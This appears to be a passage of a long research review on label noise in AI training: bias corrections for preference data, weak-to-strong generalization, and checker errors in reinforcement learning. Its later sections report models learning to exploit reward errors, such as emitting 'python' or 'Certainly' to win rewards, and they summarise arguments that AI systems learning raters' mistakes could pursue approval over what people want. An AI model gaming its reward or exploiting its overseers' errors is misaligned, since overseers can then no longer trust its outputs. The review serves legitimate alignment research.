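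*From Constitutions to Control* restricts the signs of the weights in a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of behaviours on a checklist. An undesirable behaviour cannot have a positive weight, nor a desirable one a negative weight. Penalising sycophancy in this way made the ratings of identical texts depend less on whether the user had expressed approval or disapproval. Like the other corrections, this works only for biases that the developer already knows about and considers undesirable.

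### Estimating a flip probability for each comparison

Other methods try to learn which comparisons are wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, introduced FA-DPO, which extends the correction for random flips by giving each comparison i its own flip probability ε_i:

noisy P = (1 − ε_i)P + ε_i(1 − P)

A small logistic model, the flip model, predicts ε_i from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the language model and their current scores. Training alternates between the flip model and the language model. A warm-up trains the flip model first, using what the language model has learned early in training, when networks tend to pick up general patterns and have not yet memorised errors.

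Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback with simulated label flips that depended on features of this kind. With 40% of the labels flipped, a one-billion-parameter model picked the better response 51.9% of the time when trained with ordinary DPO and 70.8% of the time when trained with FA-DPO. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the figures were 65.0% and 78.9%. The test favoured FA-DPO because the flips came from a logistic formula like the one FA-DPO uses, although it was given only the length features.

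FA-DPO can't represent a preference for longer responses because its inputs include the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference, but not which response is longer. It can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when the lengths differ, but not that the mistakes favour the longer response. The flip formula has the same limitation, because when two responses are equally good, P is one half and noisy P is also one half, whatever the flip probability. But raters with a λ of 0.5 choose the longer of two such responses 62% of the time when it has 100 extra words. The model can match that figure only by giving the longer response a higher score.

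The method's two guarantees also depend on each other. Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO recovers the clean preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and that it finds the right flip probabilities if the preference model is already correct. In practice, neither is known at the start. The warm-up fits the flip model to what the language model has learned by then, which can include the errors if they follow a simple pattern.

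### Lowering the weight of suspicious comparisons

Luo and colleagues took a different approach in RW-DPO, which doesn't need to know what causes the errors. Their method gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded choice as

wP + (1 − w)(1 − P)

where P is the model's probability for that choice. A weight of 1 means full trust, 0.5 means that the comparison has no influence, and 0 reverses the label. The procedure first trains with ordinary DPO. It then lowers the weights of the comparisons that the model strongly contradicts, trains again with the new weights, and repeats. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 wherever the model agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly.

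Luo and colleagues first tested the method in simulations where the true score is a weighted sum of features. The table gives averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The total error is the distance between the fitted and true weights, relative to the size of the true weights. The direction error is the angle between them in radians. The direction of the weights determines how responses rank, and their size determines how far apart the scores are.

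| Training | Random flips: total error | Random flips: direction | Feature-dependent flips: total error | Feature-dependent flips: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.378 | 0.526 | 0.566 |
| True labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |

With random flips, RW-DPO removed about half of the extra total error, mostly by correcting the size of the scores. The feature-dependent flips followed a feature unrelated to the true preference, much like a length bias. With these flips, RW-DPO removed about 28% of the extra total error but only 6% of the extra error in direction, so most of the false ranking rule remained.

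Luo and colleagues' guarantee requires the first round of DPO to point in roughly the right direction. Suppose raters follow a rule that mixes quality with length, so their labels are wrong exactly where the rule disagrees with quality alone. A model that has learned this rule contradicts none of the labels, so every weight stays at 1. If the raters are less consistent, the labels that contradict the model include many of the correct ones. In the example with 300 extra words, the fitted score favours the worse response, so any labels that are down-weighted come from the 38% of raters who chose the better one.

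The method works best when the flips are rare and obvious. When Luo and colleagues flipped only comparisons with a true gap of at least 3.5, at rates of 5% and 10%, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and only 0.8% of the correct labels.

They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, but tested only random label flips. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored its responses higher than those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels.

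| Labels flipped | DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO's results didn't get worse as the flip rate rose, but detecting flipped labels can't fully explain this, because the method caught only about 30% of them. A competing method, PLC-DPO, had almost the same average win rate (54.0% against RW-DPO's 54.1%), even though it spread its corrections over flipped and correct labels as if at random.

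### Why close calls resist correction

With one judgment per comparison, no method can reliably identify flipped labels on pairs of responses of similar quality, because these flips look like the ordinary disagreement the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

Close comparisons contain most of the information about the size of the score gaps, as Luo and colleagues point out, so leaving them alone doesn't solve the problem. The better response wins almost every time whether the gap is 8 or 10. With a gap of 0.5, it wins 62% of the time. If 10% of those comparisons are flipped, it wins 60% of the time, the same rate as with a gap of 0.4 and no flips. Flips among close comparisons therefore bias every estimate of how far apart the scores should be, even though clear comparisons can still establish the ranking rule.

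A length bias of half a unit per 100 words also has its largest effect on close calls. An extra 100 words moves an even split to 62%, but when the true gap is 4, adding them to the worse response lowers the better one's share only from 98% to 97%. Close calls therefore reveal the most about the bias, even though nobody can tell a wrong choice from a reasonable one in them.

### Using outside information about the raters

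The remaining option is to use information from outside the comparisons. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's choices probably match their real values, given the limits of their knowledge and judgment. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. This approach requires the developer to know or estimate where the raters' judgment is weak.

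A small set of trusted labels can replace that knowledge. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a language model labels many comparisons cheaply and people label a few. The method estimates the language model's bias from the difference between the two training gradients on comparisons with both kinds of label, then uses this estimate to correct the gradient from the rest of the data. A full correction removes the bias on average, but it leaves a sampling error that only more human labels can reduce. ABC-Align therefore corrects only part of the bias when there are too few human labels to estimate it well.

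The correction also assumes that the trusted labels are right and cover the same kinds of prompts and responses as the other labels. If the people who provide them favour longer responses with a λ of 0.5, the method treats q + 0.5L as the true score and corrects the language model's labels towards it.

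## Errors a stronger learner can predict

A reward model can learn a rater's bias only if it can detect what triggers it. Learners differ in what they can detect, so the same wrong labels can act as random noise for one network and as a learnable pattern for another.

Suppose a software fault reverses the label of every film review whose word count is a multiple of five, which is about 20% of them. A network that can't count words this precisely can't tell which labels are reversed, so the fault acts like 20% random flips, and with enough data the network learns to judge every review correctly. A network that can count words learns to give the wrong answer whenever the count is a multiple of five, so it matches all of the recorded labels but only about 80% of the clean ones.

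An error is predictable for a learner if that learner can forecast it from the input. The fault above is deterministic, but the first network still cannot predict it.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The main experiments on predictable errors come from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models to label training data for larger ones. They wanted an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each experiment had three steps:

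1. Fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels.
2. Let it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how accurate it can be. This accuracy is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

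PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

In one test the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that got 56.6% of ImageNet pictures right. The student was a linear classifier on the features of DINO, a newer image model trained without labels. It reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's errors did no harm.

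Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on language models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0 with the smallest supervisors to over 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size |
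| Reward modelling on ChatGPT comparisons | Usually about 0.1, almost never over 0.2 |

Reward models recovered the least, and Burns and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. First training the student to predict the text of the responses, without preference labels, added 0.1 to 0.2 to the fraction recovered.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

These results don't show which errors the students copied, or why, so Burns and colleagues controlled the errors directly in an appendix experiment. They used SciQ, a set of science questions, and took a mid-sized language model's internal features for each question and proposed answer. Supervisors and students were both linear classifiers that used these features to judge whether the answer was correct. The supervisor could use only the first k features, while the student could use all of them, so any student could copy its supervisor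 exactly by ignoring the rest.

The supervisors learned from 10,000 correct labels and then labelled another 13,000 examples for the students. The students barely outperformed their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with the supervisors far more often than the supervisors were right, so the students had learned many of the supervisors' errors. Agreement stayed below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

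The students then trained on correct labels, some of which had been flipped at random so that the set was exactly as accurate as a supervisor's labels. This time the students were substantially more accurate than their labels. A linear classifier can reproduce another linear classifier's mistakes on new questions, but it can't predict which labels were flipped at random.

In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. Students with all the features recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. If that supervisor were right 80% of the time and 20% of its labels were flipped, 68% of the labels would be correct. The student would reach about 80% accuracy but no higher, because the supervisor's own errors are predictable.

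Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole language models on labels with six kinds of error. The error rate was the same for all six.

| Name | Examples with wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those that the small model gets wrong |
| Random | Chosen at random |
| Longest prompt | Those with the most characters |
| Shortest prompt | Those with the fewest characters |
| Unconfident | Those about which the ceiling model is least sure |
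| Confidently correct | Those that the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence |

PGR varied widely between them. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but with a weak supervisor's errors they often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. They began to do so much sooner when the longest prompts had the wrong labels, presumably because length is so easy to detect. The last two rows resemble the minimum-gap and maximum-gap placements of Oyen and colleagues, who found that errors on the clearest examples were the most harmful.

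### Writing the weak label into the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's errors trivial to predict. They added the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", to every prompt and asked what the student thought, so the student could match its training labels just by copying the verdict.

| Training | Average PGR, original prompts | Average PGR, verdict in the prompt |
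|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss in the second row trains the student on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, with the student's answer making up to 75% of the target. A student that already favours the right answer can then keep it when the label is wrong. When the verdict is in the prompt, the student soon copies the supervisor's answer, so the extra term probably reinforces the copying. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, and the average of 0.046 has an uncertainty of 0.108.

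The students in this test had the same pretraining and the same wrong labels as before. The added sentence only made the errors easier to predict, and nearly all of the improvement over the supervisor disappeared. Outside such a test, a model has to work out what label its supervisor would give, so 0.002 is a worst case.

Several remedies for noisy labels also failed on ordinary weak labels. Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from a noise-robust loss, more dropout or low-rank adaptation. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

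### Larger students copied fewer natural errors

Greater ability does not always make errors more predictable. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with the natural errors of their small supervisor models, even though training rewarded agreement and larger students had more capacity to fit the errors. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

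This finding is partly another way of saying that larger students were more accurate, because a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right when there are only two possible labels.

All the students still copied some errors. Their overall agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time, and its student agrees with 95% of the right labels and 60% of the wrong ones. The student is then right 78.5% of the time and agrees with the supervisor 84.5% of the time, compared with 61% if their mistakes were unrelated. Some of that difference could come from questions that are hard for both models, so agreement can overstate copying.

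The accuracy curves are better evidence. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. The student saw each comparison only once, so it must have been learning a rule that predicted the supervisor's errors on new comparisons, rather than memorising individual labels.

Early stopping is also harder than under uniform noise, where noisy held-out labels can be used to choose when to stop. On the language tasks, stopping at the true peak would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. Stopping based on weak held-out labels achieved only about a third of that gain.

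Burns and colleagues warn that their main results may overstate how well human supervision would work. Pretraining doesn't specifically teach a large model to imitate small models, but it does train the model on an enormous amount of human writing. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. Training such a model on human judgments could teach it to answer as a person would, even when it could answer correctly. This would resemble the test with the verdict in the prompt more than the experiments with natural errors.

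### When copying an error has a cost

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can correct its teacher even if the teacher's errors follow a fixed rule. In their theory, this can happen only if the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

Take all the labelled examples of one true class, and let α be the share that the teacher mislabels, which must be below one half. Two examples are neighbours if they are close in some chosen sense, such as two paraphrases of the same review. The argument needs two assumptions:

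- Robustness: the student gives neighbours the same answer.
- Expansion: if the student is right on a share p of the correctly labelled examples, at least a share cp of the mislabelled examples have one of these as a neighbour. The number c measures how closely the two groups are connected.

A robust student is therefore also right on at least a share cp of the mislabelled examples. On each of these, it disagrees with the recorded label and agrees with the clean one. On the correctly labelled examples, the recorded and clean labels are the same. Subtracting one error rate from the other gives

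error on clean labels − error on recorded labels ≤ α(1 − cp) − αcp = α(1 − 2cp)

The theorem's conditions in effect guarantee that p is at least 3/4, which leads to the published bound for a fully robust student:

error on clean labels ≤ error on recorded labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

A further term allows for examples on which the student is not robust. Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of the examples and the student disagrees with 20% of the teacher's labels. With c = 0.9, the student's error on clean labels is at most 13%, so it must be more accurate than its teacher. With c = 0, the limit is 40%, so the student may be less accurate.

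Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The student was a linear classifier on SentenceBERT features, which represent the meaning of a text. The table gives their estimates of c and the limits from a tighter version of the bound.

| True sentiment | Teacher's error | Estimated c | Limit on student's error | Student's error |
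|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. The theory correctly indicated both results. The evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset and the search for c can miss the sets of examples that expand least.

A student that only counts words could reproduce the teacher's rule perfectly by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" alone, and it would then correct none of the teacher's errors. Here the simpler learner predicts the errors more easily. How easily a learner predicts them depends on how it represents its inputs, and its general ability is an unreliable guide. The theory also fits the test with the verdict in the prompt. A student that copies the verdict changes its answer when only the verdict changes, so it isn't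 robust and the guarantee doesn't apply.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact account of which supervisor errors a linear student copies when it has fixed features and is trained with squared error. The paper splits the supervisor's error into a part the student's features can represent and a part they can't. With unlimited data and no regularisation, the student copies all of the first part and removes the second. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

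Li and Cai also show that determining whether a student has improved on its supervisor requires clean labels, not just unlabelled data. They construct two cases in which the supervisor gives the same labels and the student learns the same answers, but the correct answers differ. The student does worse than the supervisor in one case (squared error of 4.25 versus 3.25) and better in the other (8.25 versus 11.25).

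Students can also outperform their teachers for other reasons. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that stronger regularisation can smooth out errors the teacher picked up from noise in its own training data, but only if the teacher's regularisation was too weak. A student can also do better because its features suit the task better, or because it learns the easy part of the task from the teacher while keeping harder skills from its pretraining.

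### Later experiments

Models trained by weak supervisors still tend to do worse than models trained on correct labels, according to *Trust Functions* (2026). The three recent experiments below varied the errors in newer models, but none repeated the prompt test.

Khan and Misri make the most direct comparison. Their text model lost 7.4 points of accuracy when they replaced 20% of its labels with the wrong option that models trained on the original labels rated most plausible, compared with 3.4 points for random errors at the same rate. The right label still outnumbered the wrong one by four to one, so the extra damage probably comes from ambiguous messages and limited data. They ran each version once and used the test items to choose the wrong options, which may exaggerate the difference. They also didn't try a fixed but implausible wrong option, so it is unclear whether consistency or plausibility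 caused the harm. Language models seem to make errors of this kind. When a second model relabelled the test items, it chose the same plausible wrong option in about half of its disagreements on multiple-choice questions (16 of 33).

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that rely on misleading cues. For example, if nearly all the cows in a teacher's training pictures stand in pastures and nearly all the camels in deserts, the teacher may judge the animal partly by the background. They tested pretrained image models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, on four datasets with such imbalances. When the students' unlabelled pictures had the same imbalance as the teachers' training set, students did better than their teachers on average in all four datasets. Giving students a more balanced set of pictures reduced this gain.

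In the simplest case of their theory, the student can't represent the teacher's background cue, so it learns the teacher's average behaviour over the unlabelled pictures. That average is most accurate when the unlabelled pictures have the same mix of backgrounds the teacher trained on. With a different mix, the student inherits more of the teacher's error, and the increase is proportional to the square of the difference between the two mixes' shares of unusual pictures. Adding more pictures with the wrong mix doesn't remove this error.

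To remedy this, they retrained the student with a noise-robust loss on the examples it was most confident about. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from the same loss in language models, but they hadn't combined it with this kind of selection.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) compared 12 pairs of language models on 15 datasets, measuring how much more similar two models' answers were than their accuracies would produce by chance. Students gained more from weak labels on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. This is a correlation, but it fits the theory, since a student is unlikely to correct mistakes it would make itself. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, a supervisor from a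 newer generation may make fewer errors, but its student may correct a smaller share of them.

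## Random and systematic errors in reinforcement-learning rewards

In supervised training, a network can copy labelling errors but can't make them more frequent, because the training examples are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on rewards for responses it has just written. If an error in the reward favours some property of a response, training makes that property more common, so the error affects more of the next batch.

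Most experiments on reward errors use maths or programming tasks. A checker program compares the model's answer with an answer key or runs the model's code on tests, then gives a reward of 1 or 0. A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call errors random if their probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on other properties of the question or response. If we treat "correct" and "wrong" as two classes, their random errors are class-dependent noise and their systematic errors are feature-dependent noise.

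### How random errors scale the learning signal

Let r* be the reward a response deserves, ρ⁺ the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and ρ⁻ the share of correct responses that it rejects. A wrong response then earns ρ⁺ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both cases:

expected reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

The first term is a bonus that every response gets. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the basis of most of these experiments, samples several responses to each question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and makes the above-average responses more likely. The subtraction removes the bonus. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explain in a review of 58 studies, this leaves the learning signal multiplied by

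J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If a checker accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, correct responses receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so the difference, J, is 0.7. Natarajan and colleagues divide by the same factor to correct for noise in two-class labels. When both error rates are ε, J equals 1 − 2ε.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so random errors weaken the training signal more late in training. With the checker above, the signal is about 70% as strong as it would be with clean rewards when the model is right half the time, but only 23% as strong when the model is right 99% of the time. At 99% accuracy, clean rewards would hardly vary, so most of the variation comes from the errors.

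Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* what this implies for a model that sometimes solves the problem. If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%, and the errors only slow the rise. If J is zero, accuracy doesn't change systematically, and if J is negative, it falls to zero. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. For labels, the same factor of 0.5 would require four times as much data. Their estimate is lower because it follows the average update and leaves out sampling error.

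One experiment randomly flipped a checker's verdicts on Python programs written by a language model with 3 billion parameters. The model solved 12.8% of the test problems before training.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
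| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, and dividing the rewards by their standard deviation can explain this. At the starting accuracy, a checker that rejects 70% of correct programs rewards only about 4% of all programs. The rewards therefore vary little, and dividing by their standard deviation makes the signal more than twice as strong as when the checker accepts 70% of incorrect programs. The formula predicts the reverse once the model is right more than half the time.

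### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by training two base models with no assistant training, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. The researchers started with a correct checker and added one kind of error at a time. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| Errors added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
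|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

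Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo ended well below the result it reached with error-free rewards when the checker rejected half of the model's correct answers. Systematic rejections also mostly caused delays, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic.

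Systematically accepting wrong responses was much more harmful. Suppose a model solves 20% of the sums and "python" appears in 5% of its wrong responses. The initial false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95, so the rule for random errors predicts almost normal learning. But a response with the keyword always earns 1, while other responses earn 0.2 on average, so training makes the keyword more common. Once nearly every response contains it, ρ⁺ is close to 1 and J is close to 0. All the responses to a question then get the same reward, which provides no learning signal.

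Something similar happened when the checker accepted near misses. The false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving.

The initial error rate did not predict the damage well. Egashira and colleagues also had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that one-sided errors push the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, whereas two-sided errors still favour answers close to the right one.

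### Why the two keywords had different effects

The models learned the style of response that goes with the rewarded keyword, rather than simply inserting it into their usual answers. When the keyword was "Certainly", they worked through the sum step by step and were mostly correct. When it was "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and stated an arbitrary number as its output instead of working out the sum.

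Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a keyword's conditional advantage. They score the untrained model's responses with the correct checker, compare each score with the average for the same question, and average the results over the responses that contain the keyword. A positive value means responses with the keyword are correct more often than those without it.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

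| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompany correct work led to a plateau whether they were common or rare at first. Phrases that accompany wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common enough, and otherwise tended to disappear. With "reason step by", the model eventually repeated its instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was probably too rare to become dominant before the model got good at the sums. A keyword's reward advantage over ordinary responses is 1 minus their accuracy, so it shrinks as the model improves.

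An error also does less harm if it is inconsistent. When "python" triggered a false positive only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker. A wrong response containing "python" then received an average reward of 0.5, so a model that could solve more than half of the sums got more reward by doing the arithmetic.

A model also has to be able to produce the trigger. An assistant-trained Qwen model never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it. When the checker accepted responses within a certain length range, most runs were only delayed and the false-positive rate stayed below 30%, apparently because the models couldn't control the length of their responses well enough to exploit the error.

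### Where the J rule falls short

The best-known evidence that models tolerate random errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They reversed the rewards for a random share of maths questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With rewards reversed on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), Qwen-2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard maths test, compared with 75.9% using correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% with rewards reversed on only 30% of the questions (J = 0.4), although the rule predicts only slower learning at that level.

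Qwen's result may depend a lot on what the model already knew. Lv and colleagues also rewarded it for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and its score peaked at 70.2%. They conclude that the training mainly brought out reasoning skills the model had learned in pretraining.

The model may also have seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 models don't transfer to the Llama and OLMo families. Gupta and Joshi cite its finding that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that contamination alone doesn't explain the tolerance of noisy rewards, which also depends on how well a model's existing abilities suit the task. Either way, tolerating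 a 40% error rate on this test is weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning averages out errors when a model has to learn something new.

The effect of random errors also depends on the training set-up. Gupta and Joshi cite El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), who found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but not the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training need not close the gap.

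It is also unclear whether flipping rewards for whole questions is worse than flipping them for single responses. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single responses only slows learning. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that flipping 10% of single responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups of responses lowered it by less than 2 points.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that random flips are a poor model of real checkers, which usually give identical answers the same verdict. A more realistic error is a wrong answer in the answer key. The checker then rejects every correct response to that question, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J is minus the share of wrong responses that match the key. Training therefore rewards the key's wrong answer whenever the model gives it, and if the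 model never does, J is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, tested both cases on 800 maths problems. Their model averaged 24.8% on six maths tests before training. When 90% of the keys contained answers the model was unlikely to give, it still reached 36.2%. When the wrong keys were mistakes the model had just made, it fell to 21.7%. A rough average of J over all the questions fits this result. With 90% wrong keys, the average turns negative if more than about 11% of the wrong responses match those keys.

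But the rule fails in Zhu and Kang's experiments. They removed 16.4% of the original dataset, including many supposedly wrong answers that were correct, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, whose keys were all wrong answers from the same model. J can't be positive on any of these problems, yet training improved the model's accuracy with a single attempt per problem. The trained model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct keys, and about the same as one rewarded only for using the required answer format. Random whole numbers as keys should have had little effect, since they make J close to zero, but they lowered accuracy below its starting level.

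Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of real human errors. They checked 600 questions that ask for a database query and found that 62% of the human-written reference queries needed correction. Across five models, training on the original queries gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### From automatic checkers to human preferences

All of these rewards come from automatic checkers on tasks with a definite right answer, so applying the results to rewards learned from human preferences is an inference. A reward model that favors long answers, which a language model can easily write, could act like the "Certainly" checker. But a reward model outputs a graded score, so ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ have no direct equivalent. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also usually limits how far training can exploit an error.

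Lv and colleagues also ran the closest experiment to this setting. They trained reward models on pairs of responses that people had rated for helpfulness, and used versions that picked the better response 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. Language models trained with the 85% and 75% versions were almost equally good, with a net win rate of 4% for the model trained with the 85% version. The 65% version gave much worse results, but its scores also varied less, so lower accuracy may not be the only cause. The experiment didn't separate random errors from systematic ones.

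Gupta and Joshi mostly left learned preference models out of their review, but they cite two studies that are more relevant. Wang and colleagues (2026) built known biases into language models that graded responses against a list of criteria. Models trained on those grades learned to exploit six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) directly studied reinforcement learning from preferences and found that feature-dependent errors significantly weakened a leading noise-robust method in some settings.

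## The argument over what label-noise results imply for AI alignment

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, disagree about what Rolnick and colleagues' digit experiment implies for their field. Optimists take it as a sign that flawed human ratings will reduce performance only slightly. Pessimists expect a powerful system to learn the raters' mistakes and exploit them, possibly with fatal results.

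### Yudkowsky's argument and Davis's question

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, made the pessimistic case in item 20 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). It can be laid out in four steps:

1. People who rate an AI system's outputs make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
2. The best way to predict their ratings therefore includes predicting their errors.
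3. A system that learns faithfully from the ratings learns what raters will approve of, which differs from what people want.
4. A system that perfectly learns and perfectly maximises this approval kills the people who gave it.

Yudkowsky considers this a fact about the environment rather than the learning algorithm. If the ratings contain a pattern of mistakes, a better algorithm only learns the pattern more exactly.

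Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), written to explore doubts about the pessimistic case, sets label-noise results against this kind of argument. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues that raters will sometimes approve of things that only look good, so training favours a system that models the rating process over one that shares the raters' goals. Simplicia, the optimist, finds this plausible as philosophy but doesn't see how it fits the evidence. Networks can learn to recognise digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided the right label stays slightly more common than any wrong one. Simplicia asks why biased ratings shouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance instead of death, and the dialogue ends without an answer.

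Davis first wrote "twenty wrong labels", which a reader pointed out was impossible. With ten digits, the right label can't stay the most common if wrong labels outnumber right ones by more than nine to one. Two of every twenty random labels are right by chance, so the experiment's actual ratio of wrong to right labels was six to one.

### Which predictable errors do harm

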